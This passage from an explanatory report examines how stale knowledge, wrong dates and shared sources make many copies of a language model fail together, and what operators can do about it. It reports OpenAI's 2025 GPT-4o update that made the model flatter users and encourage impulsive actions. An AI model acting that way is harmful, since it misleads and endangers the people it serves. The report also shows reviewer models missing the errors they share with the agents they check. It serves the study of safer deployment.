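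With a perfect search service, the fleet could answer all 1,000 questions correctly until the service failed. About 360 answers would become wrong within minutes if it failed nine months after the cutoff, and about 590 if it failed after 18 months. Search hides the model's outdated knowledge without updating it, so the same outage causes more errors in an older model. The operator can use the cutoff date to predict how many answers would become wrong, but can't predict when the service will fail.

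The training cutoff doesn't predict errors caused by an outdated index, a bad ranking or a planted page, but these errors are easier to correct than stale weights. The owner of a page can fix it in minutes and then wait for the crawler, while fixing the model's memory means changing the model. Search can greatly reduce the error rate while making the remaining errors more likely to occur in many copies at once.

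### Remedies and what they leave shared

**Separate indexes.** The travel company could send some of its queries to a second search engine with its own crawler. This helps most with outages, but also limits the effect of one engine's outdated index or odd ranking. The company would have to pay for the second service and may get worse answers from it. GPT-5.4 did substantially worse when Hu and colleagues replaced OpenAI's search with other tools. Two search brands may also share an index. For example, Zhang and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT's citations were about as concentrated as Bing's because ChatGPT relied on Bing. Even separate indexes cover the same web, so both can contain the planted page, and the copies still write similar queries.

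**Source checks.** Software can require a second source for a claim, or check who published a page before the model reads it. *Look It Up* (2025) found that poor queries and poor choice of sources caused more failures than writing the answer did, and suggests selecting pages by date and credibility. Each check adds searches, tokens and delay. A two-source rule can also reject a correct fee that appears only on the official site so far, or accept a false one that two blogs copied from a third. For a question as predictable as the visa fee, the company would do better to name the official page in advance. All the copies would then depend on that page and on the company's judgment that it is reliable.

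The company could save important pages along with the dates on which it fetched them. During an outage on 2 October, its copies could then answer "£100 as of 20 September" instead of £90 with no date. That is still wrong, but the customer can see why it might be. The company has to store the pages and keep refreshing them, and it will often know only when it fetched a page, not the date of the content. Chen and colleagues could extract a date from 43% to 93% of cited pages, depending on the assistant and the topic. A shared cache is also another possible source of errors common to every copy. If different servers refreshed their caches at different times, disagreement between copies could reveal that a page had changed, though some customers would get inconsistent answers in the meantime.

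**A notice when search fails.** This is probably the easiest of the four to add. The software that calls the search tool can detect the error and attach a line such as "Search was unavailable, so this answer may be out of date." The software should do this because the model may not mention the failure. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* recommends stopping on any error and checking that each task made a minimum number of model calls. An operator could similarly require at least one successful search before an agent acts on a current price. The drawback is that work stops during an outage, including work the model could have done correctly from memory.

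The notice doesn't change what the copies remember, so they would all still give £90, but customers would know to check. The notice also wouldn't appear when the copies read an outdated, mistaken or planted page, because the search would have succeeded.

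## Refreshing what the model knows

Search leaves a model's own knowledge out of date. A knowledge refresh updates the model itself, by changing its weights or the standing instructions that every copy reads. Developers can do this in four ways, listed here from the shallowest to the deepest:

| Route | What changes | Main cost | What may stay old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice in the system prompt | text that every copy reads | extra tokens in every request, and someone to keep the text current | everything the notice leaves out |
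| Edit to selected weights | a small part of the network | finding each changed fact and checking for side effects | facts that follow from the edited one |
| Further training on recent text | most or all of the weights | computing time, and retesting the whole model | facts that older text repeats more often |
| New model | all of the weights | a complete training run | the same facts, and anything after the new cutoff |

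### Facts added by hand

On 12 June 2026, three days after releasing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic suspended access to both models to comply with American export controls. The Department of Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Bove (2026) reported Fable 5's return in the *Fortune* article *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

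Claude Haiku 4.5's reliable knowledge ends in January 2025, so it can't have learned about the suspension in training. Anthropic therefore added a notice to the model's prompt in the company's apps. The company gives the dates, explains that the notice is the model's only source on the events, and tells the model to confirm the suspension instead of denying it. It also tells the model to look for newer information if it can search. Willison quotes the same notice from the prompt for Claude Opus 5 and says it is meant to prevent wrong answers about the export controls.

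A notice takes effect in the next conversation, but only for models whose prompts someone has updated. On 2 September, Willison found only two prompts on Haiku 4.5's page, dated October 2025 and January 2026. Copies of Haiku 4.5 therefore had no notice for at least 82 days after the suspension began, though they had one by 23 October. Developers who use Haiku 4.5 through the API don't get Anthropic's prompt, so their copies still lack the notice unless the developers write one.

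Adding this notice costs little. It has about 140 words, or perhaps 200 tokens, so a million requests would add 200 million tokens. An outside developer would pay $2,000 for them at Fable 5.1's standard input price of $10 per million tokens. Anthropic's documentation page *Claude Fable 5.1* lists a price of $0.25 per million for text that the servers have already processed and stored, which would reduce the bill to $50.

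But notices are impractical for large changes. When Vietnam reorganised its local government in 2025, more than 10,000 units changed. At 20 tokens for each pair of old and new names, a complete list would take about 210,000 tokens. That would fit in Fable 5.1's prompt, which can hold a million, but it would add about $2 to every request at the standard price.

Someone also has to keep the text current. Anthropic listed Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 among its most recent models in Fable 5.1's prompt of 1 September. By 23 October, all three had successors, and Anthropic had updated the list in Haiku 4.5's prompt. By 9 November, it had changed that list again to add Fable 5.2.

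Anthropic also uses prompts to correct facts from before the cutoff. It tells both Haiku 4.5 and Fable 5.1 to recommend the National Alliance for Eating Disorders helpline instead of the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) helpline, because NEDA's line no longer works. NEDA closed the line in 2023, so both models have probably read about the closure. But many older web pages still recommend it, and Anthropic apparently didn't want to rely on training alone.

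A model with several notices has very uneven knowledge. Haiku 4.5 can give the exact dates of the June 2026 suspension but no other information about that month. A user who gets a correct answer about the suspension could easily assume that the model's knowledge of other recent events is just as good.

### Editing selected weights

A developer can also change a fact inside the network. One approach treats a layer of the model as a lookup table. Suppose the layer's weights form a matrix *W*, and the vector *k* represents "the governor of Pennsylvania". The layer outputs *Wk*, which leads the model to answer "Tom Wolf". The developer wants the same input to produce another vector, *v*, which leads to "Josh Shapiro". The smallest change to the weights that does this gives the new matrix

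$$W' = W+\frac{(v-Wk)\,k^{\top}}{k^{\top}k}.$$

For any other input *q*, the layer's output then moves by

$$W'q-Wq=(v-Wk)\,\frac{k^{\top}q}{k^{\top}k}.$$

The fraction measures how much *q* overlaps with *k*. If the developer rewords the question and the overlap is 0.9, the output moves nine-tenths as far, and the model will probably name Shapiro. A question about who signs Pennsylvania's budget may have an overlap close to zero, so the model could still name Wolf. A question about a neighbouring state's governor might have an overlap of 0.3, and the edit could then damage a correct answer. Practical methods include safeguards against such damage, but the side effects of thousands of edits can still add up.

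Editing takes little computing time. Most of the work is finding out which facts have changed, editing them and testing everything related to them. Edits can also be too narrow, much as edits to OLMo2's stated year left its verb tenses unchanged.

Existing tests make it hard to judge how well editing would work for a large real change. Phan and Nguyen (2026) point out in *ViAdminShift* that many tests use invented facts, and that even one with real changes inserts each fact separately. Real events often change thousands of connected facts at once.

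The operator of a fleet would find a mistaken edit to the model harder to detect than a mistaken notice in the prompt. The operator can read the notice, but an edit leaves no visible text, and nothing signals to the model that the edited fact is less certain than any other.

### Further training on recent text

In further training, the developer keeps adjusting the model's weights on newer text. The model can then learn about events that nobody has listed, but each training step can also damage what it learned earlier.

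Let *L*<sub>new</sub> measure how badly the model predicts new text and *L*<sub>old</sub> how badly it predicts old text. The gradient ∇*L* is the direction in which changing the weights θ increases the error fastest. Training on new text takes a small step of size η in the opposite direction, and the error on old text becomes approximately

$$L_{\text{old}}(\theta-\eta\nabla L_{\text{new}})\approx L_{\text{old}}(\theta)-\eta\,\nabla L_{\text{old}}\cdot\nabla L_{\text{new}}.$$

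If the gradients for the new and old text point in similar directions, the step reduces the error on both. If they point in opposing directions, their dot product is negative and the error on the old text rises. This is the start of the "catastrophic forgetting" that Pęzik and colleagues warn about. Developers can limit it by mixing old text into the new, but this takes more computing time and repeats some of the outdated facts.

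Updating a model shouldn't completely erase even the facts that have changed. The model should stop naming Wolf as the current governor but still name him when asked who held the office in 2020.

OpenAI gave GPT-4o newer knowledge without changing its name. According to OpenAI's release notes, quoted in Zenken's *ChatGPT's Knowledge Cutoff Has Moved to June 2024* (2025), an update on 29 January 2025 moved the model's training cutoff in ChatGPT from November 2023 to June 2024. The model's knowledge had been about 14 months old and was now about seven months old. The quoted notes don't explain the method, though further training is a plausible guess. The update also changed the model's behaviour. The Decoder reports that it improved the model's handling of images and may have made it more likely to mirror users' emoji.

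### Models that know the new map but use the old one

New training text can teach a model a fact without making the model use it. Phan and Nguyen studied this using Vietnam's administrative reorganisation of 1 July 2025, which reduced the country's 63 provinces to 34, abolished all 696 districts, and replaced 10,035 wards (here meaning all units at the lowest level, including rural communes) with 3,321. The commune of Hòa Hiệp, for example, was in Bà Rịa–Vũng Tàu province and is now in Ho Chi Minh City.

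The researchers used the official conversion table to write 7,995 questions, and they also stored the old answer for nearly every question whose answer had changed. Places that the reform did not change served as a control. They then tested 67 models on smaller sets of questions. In the main set, the models had to name the province of 80 wards whose old province had merged into one with a different name.

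Each question came in three versions. One was plain, one began with "as of" and a recent month, and one began with "after the 2025 reorganisation". Phan and Nguyen counted a model as knowing about the reform if it gave only the new province in at least half of its answers to the third version, and twenty models met that threshold.

Of those 20 models, 14 gave only the new province for at most 11% of the plain questions. Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 did so for 52% and 51%. When the "as of" date was added, the share of answers that gave only the old province fell to at most 19% for 18 of the 20 models, but it was 54% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and 62% for Claude Haiku 5.5.

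Most models did about as well with a date as with a mention of the reform, but four needed the stronger hint:

| Model | New province alone, with a date | New province alone, with the reform named |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 45% | 68% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 20% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 50% | 65% |

A question that names an abolished district may prompt an answer from the old map, so Phan and Nguyen also asked about wards by their new names. When those names had also existed before the reform, DeepSeek still gave only the old province 82% of the time and Haiku 5.5 did so 49% of the time. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 put the new province first in 85–93% of answers. Naming the old district therefore seems to explain much of the behaviour of Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, but not of the others.

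Other studies that Phan and Nguyen review found similar behaviour. In evolveQA, models often chose the current answer from a list but gave an outdated one when they had to write their own. Hossain and colleagues found that, in 4.1–10.3% of cases, four models without fine-tuning favoured an earlier office holder over a later one they also knew about. This happened much less often than in the Vietnamese tests, perhaps because a change of office holder is more familiar than a change to a whole map.

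Phan and Nguyen suggest that the old map may dominate because much more text describes it, though they didn't examine the training data. Results from successive Claude models fit a gradual shift to the new map. The four oldest models they tested, up to Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, gave the new province at most 5% of the time in any version, even though Anthropic lists their training data as running to July or August 2025, after Vietnam's National Assembly adopted the reform in June. The nine later models had learned about the reform, but without a hint, only Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 gave the new province alone more than 10% of the time.

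A later cutoff doesn't guarantee that a model will use its newest knowledge. Anthropic's *Models overview* gives the same cutoff, June 2026, for Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, but Fable gave the new province alone for only 2% of the plain questions. It mentioned the new province in 86% of answers, usually after the old one. A reader would learn about the change from these answers, but software that takes the first province named would usually record the old one.

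The models were also much more accurate about the reform's new provinces than its new wards, and a delivery company would need both. Opus 5.5 named the right new province for all 29 old provinces that had merged into differently named ones. When asked which new ward had replaced an old one, it was right 65% of the time, even when the question mentioned the reform. DeepSeek, Haiku 5.5 and two other models gave the right new province for 68–84% of wards but the right new ward for at most 4%.

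### Where to put the date

Phan and Nguyen then compared places to put the date, using 80 questions that didn't name the old province. The figures are the shares of answers that gave only the old province:

| Date in the prompt | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78–100% | 78–100% |
| "Today is…" in the system prompt | 68–100% for 10 of 12 models | 70–78% for GPT-6 and Kimi-K3 |
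| "As of…" in the question | 10–86% for 7 of 8 models | 0% for 7 of 8 models |

With reasoning off, putting the date in an earlier message or in a clock tool's result helped little, and 69–99% of answers still gave only the old province. When the clock tool was optional, five of six models never called it. The sixth, GPT-6 Luna, called it for 29% of the questions and gave the old province every time. This supports the earlier concern that models may not recognise when they need the time. They also may not use the time once they have it.

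The position of the date seems to matter as well as its wording, since moving the same "today is" sentence from the system prompt to the question helped six of eight models. Phan and Nguyen suggest that models may treat a date in the system prompt as the time of the conversation, and a date in the question as the period the answer should describe.

An operator could have software add "as of" and today's date to every question about an address. But this can also introduce errors about places that haven't changed. When the question included a date, Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3 gave the right province for unchanged wards 18 to 21 percentage points less often, usually naming a neighbouring province instead. The operator should therefore test some unchanged addresses too.

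A wrong date can undo the benefit of newer training. On the main set of 80 wards, Opus 5.5 gave only the old province in 6% of answers when the system prompt contained no date, and in at least 80% when the system prompt put the date at 1 January 2025. A server clock that is far enough behind could therefore make every copy go back to giving the old provinces, even after the developer has taught the model the new ones.

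These results cover one reform in one language, and Phan and Nguyen designed the date-placement tests after seeing some of the earlier results. The 80 wards come from only 24 old provinces, so they are not 80 independent cases. Overall rates varied by up to 10 points across repeated runs.

Those repeated runs also show when copies would disagree. When DeepSeek answered the 80 questions three times, it gave the same type of answer all three times on at least 80% of them. For Sonnet 5.5, which used the new map about half the time, the figure was as low as 56%. Copies of a model that has only partly switched to a new fact may therefore give different answers, which an operator can detect, whereas copies that always use the old map would agree.

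Newer knowledge may also help a model use search results. In a separate test, Phan and Nguyen gave models one page from before the reform and one from after it. Seven small models that didn't know about the reform gave outdated answers 14–30% of the time, compared with 0–5% for five models that did. The informed models were mostly larger, so size may explain part of the difference.

### Training a model to prefer recent facts

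Two years earlier, *Set the Clock* (Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues, 2024) had tried to change this preference for older facts. Its 20,148 questions, written from Wikipedia tables, each had at least five different answers between 2000 and 2023. Llama 2's training data ran to September 2022, but its answers best matched the facts of 2019.

The researchers tried three ways to make the model answer as of 2021 or 2022. The first added "as of year" and the target year to the question, along with five examples that had answers from that year. The second fine-tuned the model on answers from the target year without mentioning any date. The third fine-tuned it to give the most recent answer it had learned for each question and to name that answer's year.

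Fine-tuning a model on facts it has never seen can teach it to make things up. So for the second method, Zhao and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question and kept the 5,000 questions on which the samples came closest to the right answer. They wanted the training to change which remembered fact the model used rather than add new facts. The training and test questions came from different Wikipedia pages, so the model couldn't do well by memorising answers.

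Fine-tuning improved Llama 2's score on 2022 answers by up to 62% relative to the original model and worked better than prompting. Scores were higher for 2021 than for 2022 with every method, probably in part because the model's training data didn't cover the whole of 2022. Fine-tuning the model towards an earlier year, 2010, also worked, raising its score on that year's answers to 2.8 times the original.

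So a developer can change a model's default without giving it new knowledge, at least for short questions about facts that change often. Phan and Nguyen leave open whether fine-tuning or editing would do the same for the new Vietnamese map. The third method seems the safest for many copies of a model, because stating the year an answer applies to gives the user a reason to check it.

### How old a new model's knowledge is

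A new model brings the largest refresh, but its knowledge is already out of date on release day. If the release comes *D* months after the cutoff and the next model arrives *L* months later, the age of the model's knowledge rises steadily from *D* to *D* + *L*. The mean age is

$$\bar{A}=D+\frac{L}{2}.$$

If a new model comes out every four months, two months after its training cutoff, the model in use will be 2 to 6 months past its cutoff, and 4 months on average. This assumes that everyone upgrades on release day and that each cutoff is four months later than the last. A fact that was true at the cutoff and has a 5% chance of changing each month would still be true 82% of the time.

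Either assumption can fail:

| What happens | Range of ages | Mean age |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone upgrades at once | 2–6 months | 4 months |
| Everyone upgrades two months late | 4–8 months | 6 months |
| Half the users stay one model behind | 2–10 months | 6 months |
| Every second model keeps the old cutoff | 2–10 months | 6 months |

The last three cases have the same mean age, but they differ in how often copies are wrong together. Suppose a law changes between two models' cutoffs. If half the users stay one model behind, about half the copies state the old law and half the new one. In the other two cases, all the copies give the same answer, so they are either all right or all wrong.

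Recent Claude models sometimes come close to the first case. Fable 5 came out on 9 June 2026 with a January cutoff, so its knowledge was more than four months old at release and seven months old by the end of August. Fable 5.1 replaced it on 1 September with a June cutoff, reducing the age to two months.

The next model, Fable 5.2, broke the pattern. It joined Anthropic's list of current models between 23 October and 9 November, but Anthropic gives it the same June cutoff as Fable 5.1. Customers got a more capable model whose knowledge was already about four months old. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, most applications also send questions flagged by the model's biology safeguards to Opus 5, which has an even earlier cutoff, in May.

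Older models also stay in service long after their successors arrive. Anthropic was still updating Haiku 4.5's prompt in November 2026:

| Model | Reliable cutoff | Age on 1 September 2026 | Age on 9 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | June 2026 | 2 months | 4 months |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | January 2025 | 19 months | 21 months |

If a fact has a 5% chance of changing each month, what Fable 5.1 remembered about it had about an 81% chance of still being true by 9 November, compared with 34% for Haiku 4.5. Anthropic won't retire Fable 5.1 before September 2027, when its knowledge will be 14 months old.

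A company can shorten this period by withdrawing old models. OpenAI, for example, retired o3 and GPT-4.5 from ChatGPT in May 2026 (*Model Release Notes*, 2026). But moving all users to the newest model also exposes them all to its faults.

### Mistakes that reach every copy

Suppose an employee had typed "30 July" instead of "30 June" in the notice about the export controls. Every copy that received the notice would give the wrong date, and the instruction to confirm the events accurately would discourage those copies from expressing doubt. Copies with search could find the right date, but the others would have nothing to check the notice against. Anthropic's link to its statement would help users who followed it. Once someone corrected the notice, every new conversation would get the right date.

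False information in recent training text is much harder to remove. During the suspension, Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), a technology website, wrongly reported that Anthropic had restored Fable 5 on 18 June, but it had corrected the report by 22 June. If a developer's crawler had saved the page before the correction, the false date could have gone into the next model's training data. There is no evidence that any model learned this error, but the risk of such errors is higher with recent news because other writers have had less time to correct it.

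The end of the suspension could cause a similar problem without any false report. Fable 5.1's cutoff is the end of June, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 on 1 July, so Fable 5.1 could have learned that Fable 5 was unavailable without learning that it came back. Fable 5.1's prompt describes Fable 5.1 as generally available but doesn't mention the suspension.

A refresh can also damage answers that were right before. In the Vietnamese study, Haiku 5.5 correctly answered 99% of questions about places in the control group when the questions contained no hint, but only 33% when they mentioned the reform. That drop came from the wording of the questions, not from an update to the weights, but it shows how a model can apply news of a change to places where nothing changed. A developer testing a refresh should include many facts that should stay the same, because testing only new facts would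 miss this damage.

The best-documented case of a faulty update reaching every copy of a model involved the model's behaviour, not outdated knowledge. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025, that made the model try too hard to please. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The update is relevant here because it also included what OpenAI calls "fresher data".

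The update combined that data with other changes, including to how the model used memory and user feedback. One change rewarded answers that earned a thumbs-up from users, who sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a good one. OpenAI had found each change beneficial when tested separately, but its early assessment was that each may have contributed to the problem once they were combined. The new data is therefore one possible cause among several.

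Testing changes one at a time leaves most combinations untested. Five changes, for example, allow 26 combinations of two or more. OpenAI did test the combined model, and got good results from both automated tests and a small user trial. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy and decided to launch.

| Date in April 2025 | What OpenAI did |
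|---|---|
| Thursday 24 | began the release |
| Friday 25 | completed it |
| Sunday 27 | changed the system prompt late at night to reduce the harm |
| Monday 28 | began returning to the earlier model, which took about 24 hours |

The new instructions reached users first, but OpenAI used them only to reduce the harm while it replaced the weights. Going back to the earlier version presumably removed the fresher data too, because the newer facts and the new behaviour were in the same weights. If OpenAI had released the data separately, it could have kept the newer facts while undoing the other changes, but it would have had to test and release more versions.

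OpenAI's first post about the rollback, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week and that one default personality can't suit them all. Not all of them would have used the faulty model, but everyone who did got the same change within two days. A second copy would have been a poor judge of whether the first was flattering the user, because it had the same tendency. Releasing an update in stages limits how many people receive a fault before anyone notices it, if the developer is testing for that kind of fault.

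## Making copies less likely to fail together

Supplying the date, adding search, and refreshing the training data mostly reduce each copy's error rate. To reduce the correlation between copies' errors more directly, an operator can run different models, release changes to a few copies at a time, and require an independent check before any irreversible action that depends on a date.

### Models from different companies

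Different models share fewer errors than copies of one model do, but they still share many. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. They used the published answers from two leaderboards:

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Agreement when both are wrong | Expected if wrong answers were random |
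|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| HELM (Stanford) | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

They also had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 jobs. The errors, measured against people's ratings, correlated at about 0.65 between typical models from different companies.

Agreement when both models are wrong differs from error correlation because it leaves out how often they miss the same question. But it does show what share of those joint errors would go unnoticed if someone compared the models' answers. If both models are wrong on 100 questions and agree on 60 of them, the comparison flags 40 errors and misses 60. The random baseline is probably too low, since some wrong answers are more plausible than others.

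Sharing a developer raised agreement on errors by 6.6 percentage points on the Hugging Face data and 2.2 on HELM. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies. An operator who replaces a weak second model with a stronger one may therefore get fewer errors, but a larger share of those errors could match the first model's. Choosing models from different companies doesn't guarantee different errors either. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra-X-v3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the HELM questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

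This affects models that review other models. When the researchers used one model's answers to grade the others, it overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, because it counted shared mistakes as correct.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared forecasts from GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all with outcomes from 2019 to 2025. Each error was the forecast probability minus the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The errors correlated at 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini.

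The models had probably read some of the outcomes in training. Spiro flagged the 27.1% of questions on which all three models were right and gave a probability above 95% or below 5%. Without those questions, the average correlation rose from 0.77 to 0.78, so leakage of this kind doesn't explain the result. But the filter can miss an outcome that only one or two models had seen, and it can remove questions that were simply easy.

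The measure itself is a bigger problem, because all three errors include the same outcome. A forecaster who always says 40% and another who always says 50% have perfectly correlated errors, even though neither has any insight into the questions. Part of the 0.77 comes from this effect, so that figure can't serve as ρ in the first section's formulas, which count answers as right or wrong.

Programs written using different models can still fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which programmers independently wrote the same missile-defence program. This time, coding agents built on models from several developers wrote 48 programs that passed an initial screening. On a million test inputs, at least two programs failed together 429 times, compared with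 115 expected from independent failures.

The researchers then tried every possible group of three programs, with each group deciding by majority vote. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. More than half of the 387 came from one program, which failed 10,469 times. About 68% of the groups never failed, but the rest failed about 416 times each on average, and none failed more than 419 times. A vote can't correct a mistake that two of the three programs share, and many programs had made the same geometric mistake of drawing a circle through three points instead of finding the smallest circle that contained them.

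*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports that a vote among five programs raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, less than half the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the prompt.

### Which differences predict separate failures

An operator who wants two models that fail on different questions could test both on thousands of questions with known answers. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for signs in ordinary writing instead. They collected 50 responses from each of 38 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts, and measured how much two models' responses had in common with a file-compression program. If *C*(*x*) is the compressed length of text *x*,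 and *xy* is the two texts joined together, the distance between them is

$$\text{NCD}(x,y)=\frac{C(xy)-\min\{C(x),C(y)\}}{\max\{C(x),C(y)\}}.$$

Two texts that share many patterns compress well together, so the distance between them is small. The researchers shuffled the characters in each response and measured again, which let them remove the part of the distance that came only from which characters the models used.

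They then tested the same models on ten families of benchmarks and calculated how much more often each pair gave the same wrong answer than chance would predict. Because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, they estimated chance from how often the other models chose each one. After they adjusted for accuracy and similarity of meaning, pairs with more distant writing patterns failed together less often. The average rank correlation between distance and shared errors was −0.216, with a 95% interval from −0.309 to −0.122. It was negative on all ten families, but clearly different from zero on only four.

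Tieman and Markou sorted pairs of models by differences in their writing patterns. The excess agreement on wrong answers fell from 0.167 in the most similar pairs to 0.086 in the most distant ones. When they sorted the pairs by differences in meaning, the excess hardly changed (0.141 to 0.139), so two models that express different ideas can still make the same mistakes. The relationship with writing patterns is weak, however, and they didn't test whether choosing distant models makes a group more reliable.

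### Why mixed models can still share a wrong date

None of these studies of different models tested date errors, so they apply here only by analogy. The more direct evidence is mixed. The same date changes different models' answers in unrelated ways, as described in the first section, so mixing models should make those errors less likely to coincide. But when Phan and Nguyen asked about Vietnam's provinces, models from several developers had learned the new map and still used the old one.

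Mixing models with different cutoffs should help with stale facts. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) lists 190 cases of "stale recall" among 3,511 samples from Llama 2, whose data ends in September 2022. Five models with cutoffs at least a year later had between 18 and 76 cases each. The models also differ in overall knowledge, and the counts don't show whether different models repeated the same outdated facts.

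Training several models on the same data wouldn't help with events after its cutoff. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, studied this problem for simple classifiers. If a kind of case makes up a share *p* of all cases, a random sample of *n* contains none of them with probability

$$(1-p)^n.$$

A sample of 1,000 examples has a 37% chance of missing a case that occurs once in a thousand. If the sample misses the case, every classifier trained on it lacks the same information, so retraining with different random settings can't reliably fix the error. Enlarging the sample to about 4,600 cuts the risk to 1%. But a larger sample of text from before the cutoff still won't contain the outcome of a later election, so the models need newer text as well as more text.

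Even models with nothing else in common will share a wrong date if they get it from the same server. An operator who mixes models should therefore use separate sources for the date, as well as choosing models with different training cutoffs.

### Trying a change on 500 copies first

A staged release, which software engineers call canarying, lets an operator keep one model without changing every copy at once. According to Google's *Canarying Releases*, this requires a way to apply a change to part of a service, a way to judge whether the change is good, and a release process that acts on the result. For changes to a model's prompt, *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends exposing 5–10% of traffic to the change for 24 to 48 hours and reversing it if quality falls.

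Suppose an operator wants to give 10,000 copies newer knowledge and first tries the update on 5% of them for two days. A bad update then reaches 500 copies instead of 10,000. But the other 9,500 copies keep the old knowledge during the trial, even if the update is good.

Let *q* be the chance that the update is bad, *a* the number of errors a good update prevents per copy per day, and *b* the number a bad update adds. The trial holds back the same copies for the same two days in either case, so it is better than an immediate release when

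$$qb>(1-q)a,\qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad q>\frac{a}{a+b}.$$

Here are two updates that each have a 5% chance of being bad. One is a routine refresh, and the other corrects a drug dose that a regulator changed yesterday:

| | Routine refresh | Urgent correction |
|---|---|---|
| Errors a good update prevents (*a*) | 0.1 per copy per day | 5 per copy per day |
| Errors a bad update adds (*b*) | 5 per copy per day | 5 per copy per day |
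| Expected errors from delaying a good update | 1,805 | 90,250 |
| Expected errors avoided by holding back a bad one | 4,750 | 4,750 |
| Risk above which a trial is better | 2% | 50% |
| Better choice at a 5% risk | trial | immediate release |

The table is based on the assumptions that all errors are equally harmful and that the operator finds and reverses a bad update after two days either way. If the update could make agents delete data, *b* should be much larger, and a trial may be worthwhile even for an urgent change. The operator could also send every copy a short notice about the new dose while trying the new weights on 500 copies.

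The size and length of the trial cancel out of the formula, but they affect which faults the operator can find. New Relic's *Canary Deploys Best Practices* reports a Google engineer's advice that a longer trial gives better data but delays the release, and a larger one is more representative but does more harm if the change is bad. If the 500 copies each handle 20 requests a day, the operator sees 20,000 requests in two days. A fault that affects one request in 1,000 should appear about 20 times, but one that affects one in 100,000 has only an 18% chance of appearing. The operator also has to measure the right thing, since OpenAI's small user trial didn't stop the sycophantic GPT-4o update that the company later withdrew.

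Some date faults won't appear in a short trial, however many requests it includes. Microsoft learned of a fault in several regions of its cloud service, Windows Azure, at 5:45 p.m. Pacific time on 28 February 2012, when it was already 29 February in GMT. The company's early assessment was that a time calculation was wrong for the leap year (Microsoft, 2012). RCPmag's *Windows Azure Suffering Major Outage* (2012) reports that the service's management functions were down worldwide. A two-day trial in January would have missed a fault that appeared only on leap day. An operator can look for such faults by setting the clock on test copies to leap day, New Year's Eve and the end of a month.

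A trial of 500 agents can also do permanent damage if the agents can change records. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) suggests that such agents may need a shadow mode, in which software logs their proposed actions without carrying them out, or human approval for each action. It also recommends deciding in advance what will stop the trial and who has authority to stop it.

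Operators who use a provider's hosted model can't always release model updates in stages. Chishti (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, warns that providers change hosted models without changing the version name, and proposes tests that operators can run themselves. Operators can more easily stage changes to their own prompts, date sources and search tools.

Staged release is standard for ordinary software, but *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) points out that researchers have seldom studied it for models whose task is changing. If the facts change during the release, comparing the new copies with last week's results can mislead, so the operator should compare them with old copies running at the same time. Nobody appears to have tested how well staged releases catch date errors in language models.

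### How one wrong date can defeat three safeguards

Other remedies work better with a correct date. A model can then put the right year in a search query and work out how old a fact is, and a reviewer can tell which rule is in force. A wrong date can cause errors in all three at once.

Suppose a law requires companies to keep tax records for five years, and an amendment extends this to seven from 1 January 2026. On 1 October 2026, an agent is deciding whether to erase a record created on 1 June 2020. The record is six years and four months old, so the company must keep it. But the server clock is a year behind, and every prompt gives the date as 1 October 2025.

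The agent searches for the rule and estimates how likely the page it finds is to be current. It assumes a 5% monthly rate of change and searches again if the chance is below 50%. A second model then reviews the decision. The table shows what happens at each step, compared with what would happen if that step had the right date:

| Step | With the right date | With the date a year early |
|---|---|---|
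| Write the query | includes "2026" and finds the seven-year rule | includes "2025" and finds a page from 1 March 2025 with the five-year rule |
| Judge the March 2025 page | 19 months old, 39% likely to hold: search again | 7 months old, 70% likely to hold: accept |
| Review against the amended law | the seven-year rule applies: refuse | the seven-year rule starts in three months: approve |

The agent calculates that the record is five years and four months old and erases it. The reviewer has the amended law and reads it correctly, but approves the deletion because its prompt contains the same wrong date. A reviewer from another company would probably do the same.

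Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, gives a formula for errors that escape a check. Let *e* be the chance that an agent makes an error in a given situation and *m* the chance that the check misses it. Across all situations, the share of actions with an error that escapes is

$$P(\text{escape})=\bar e\,\bar m+\operatorname{Cov}(e,m),$$

where the bars mark averages and the covariance is positive if the situations that cause errors also make the check miss them.

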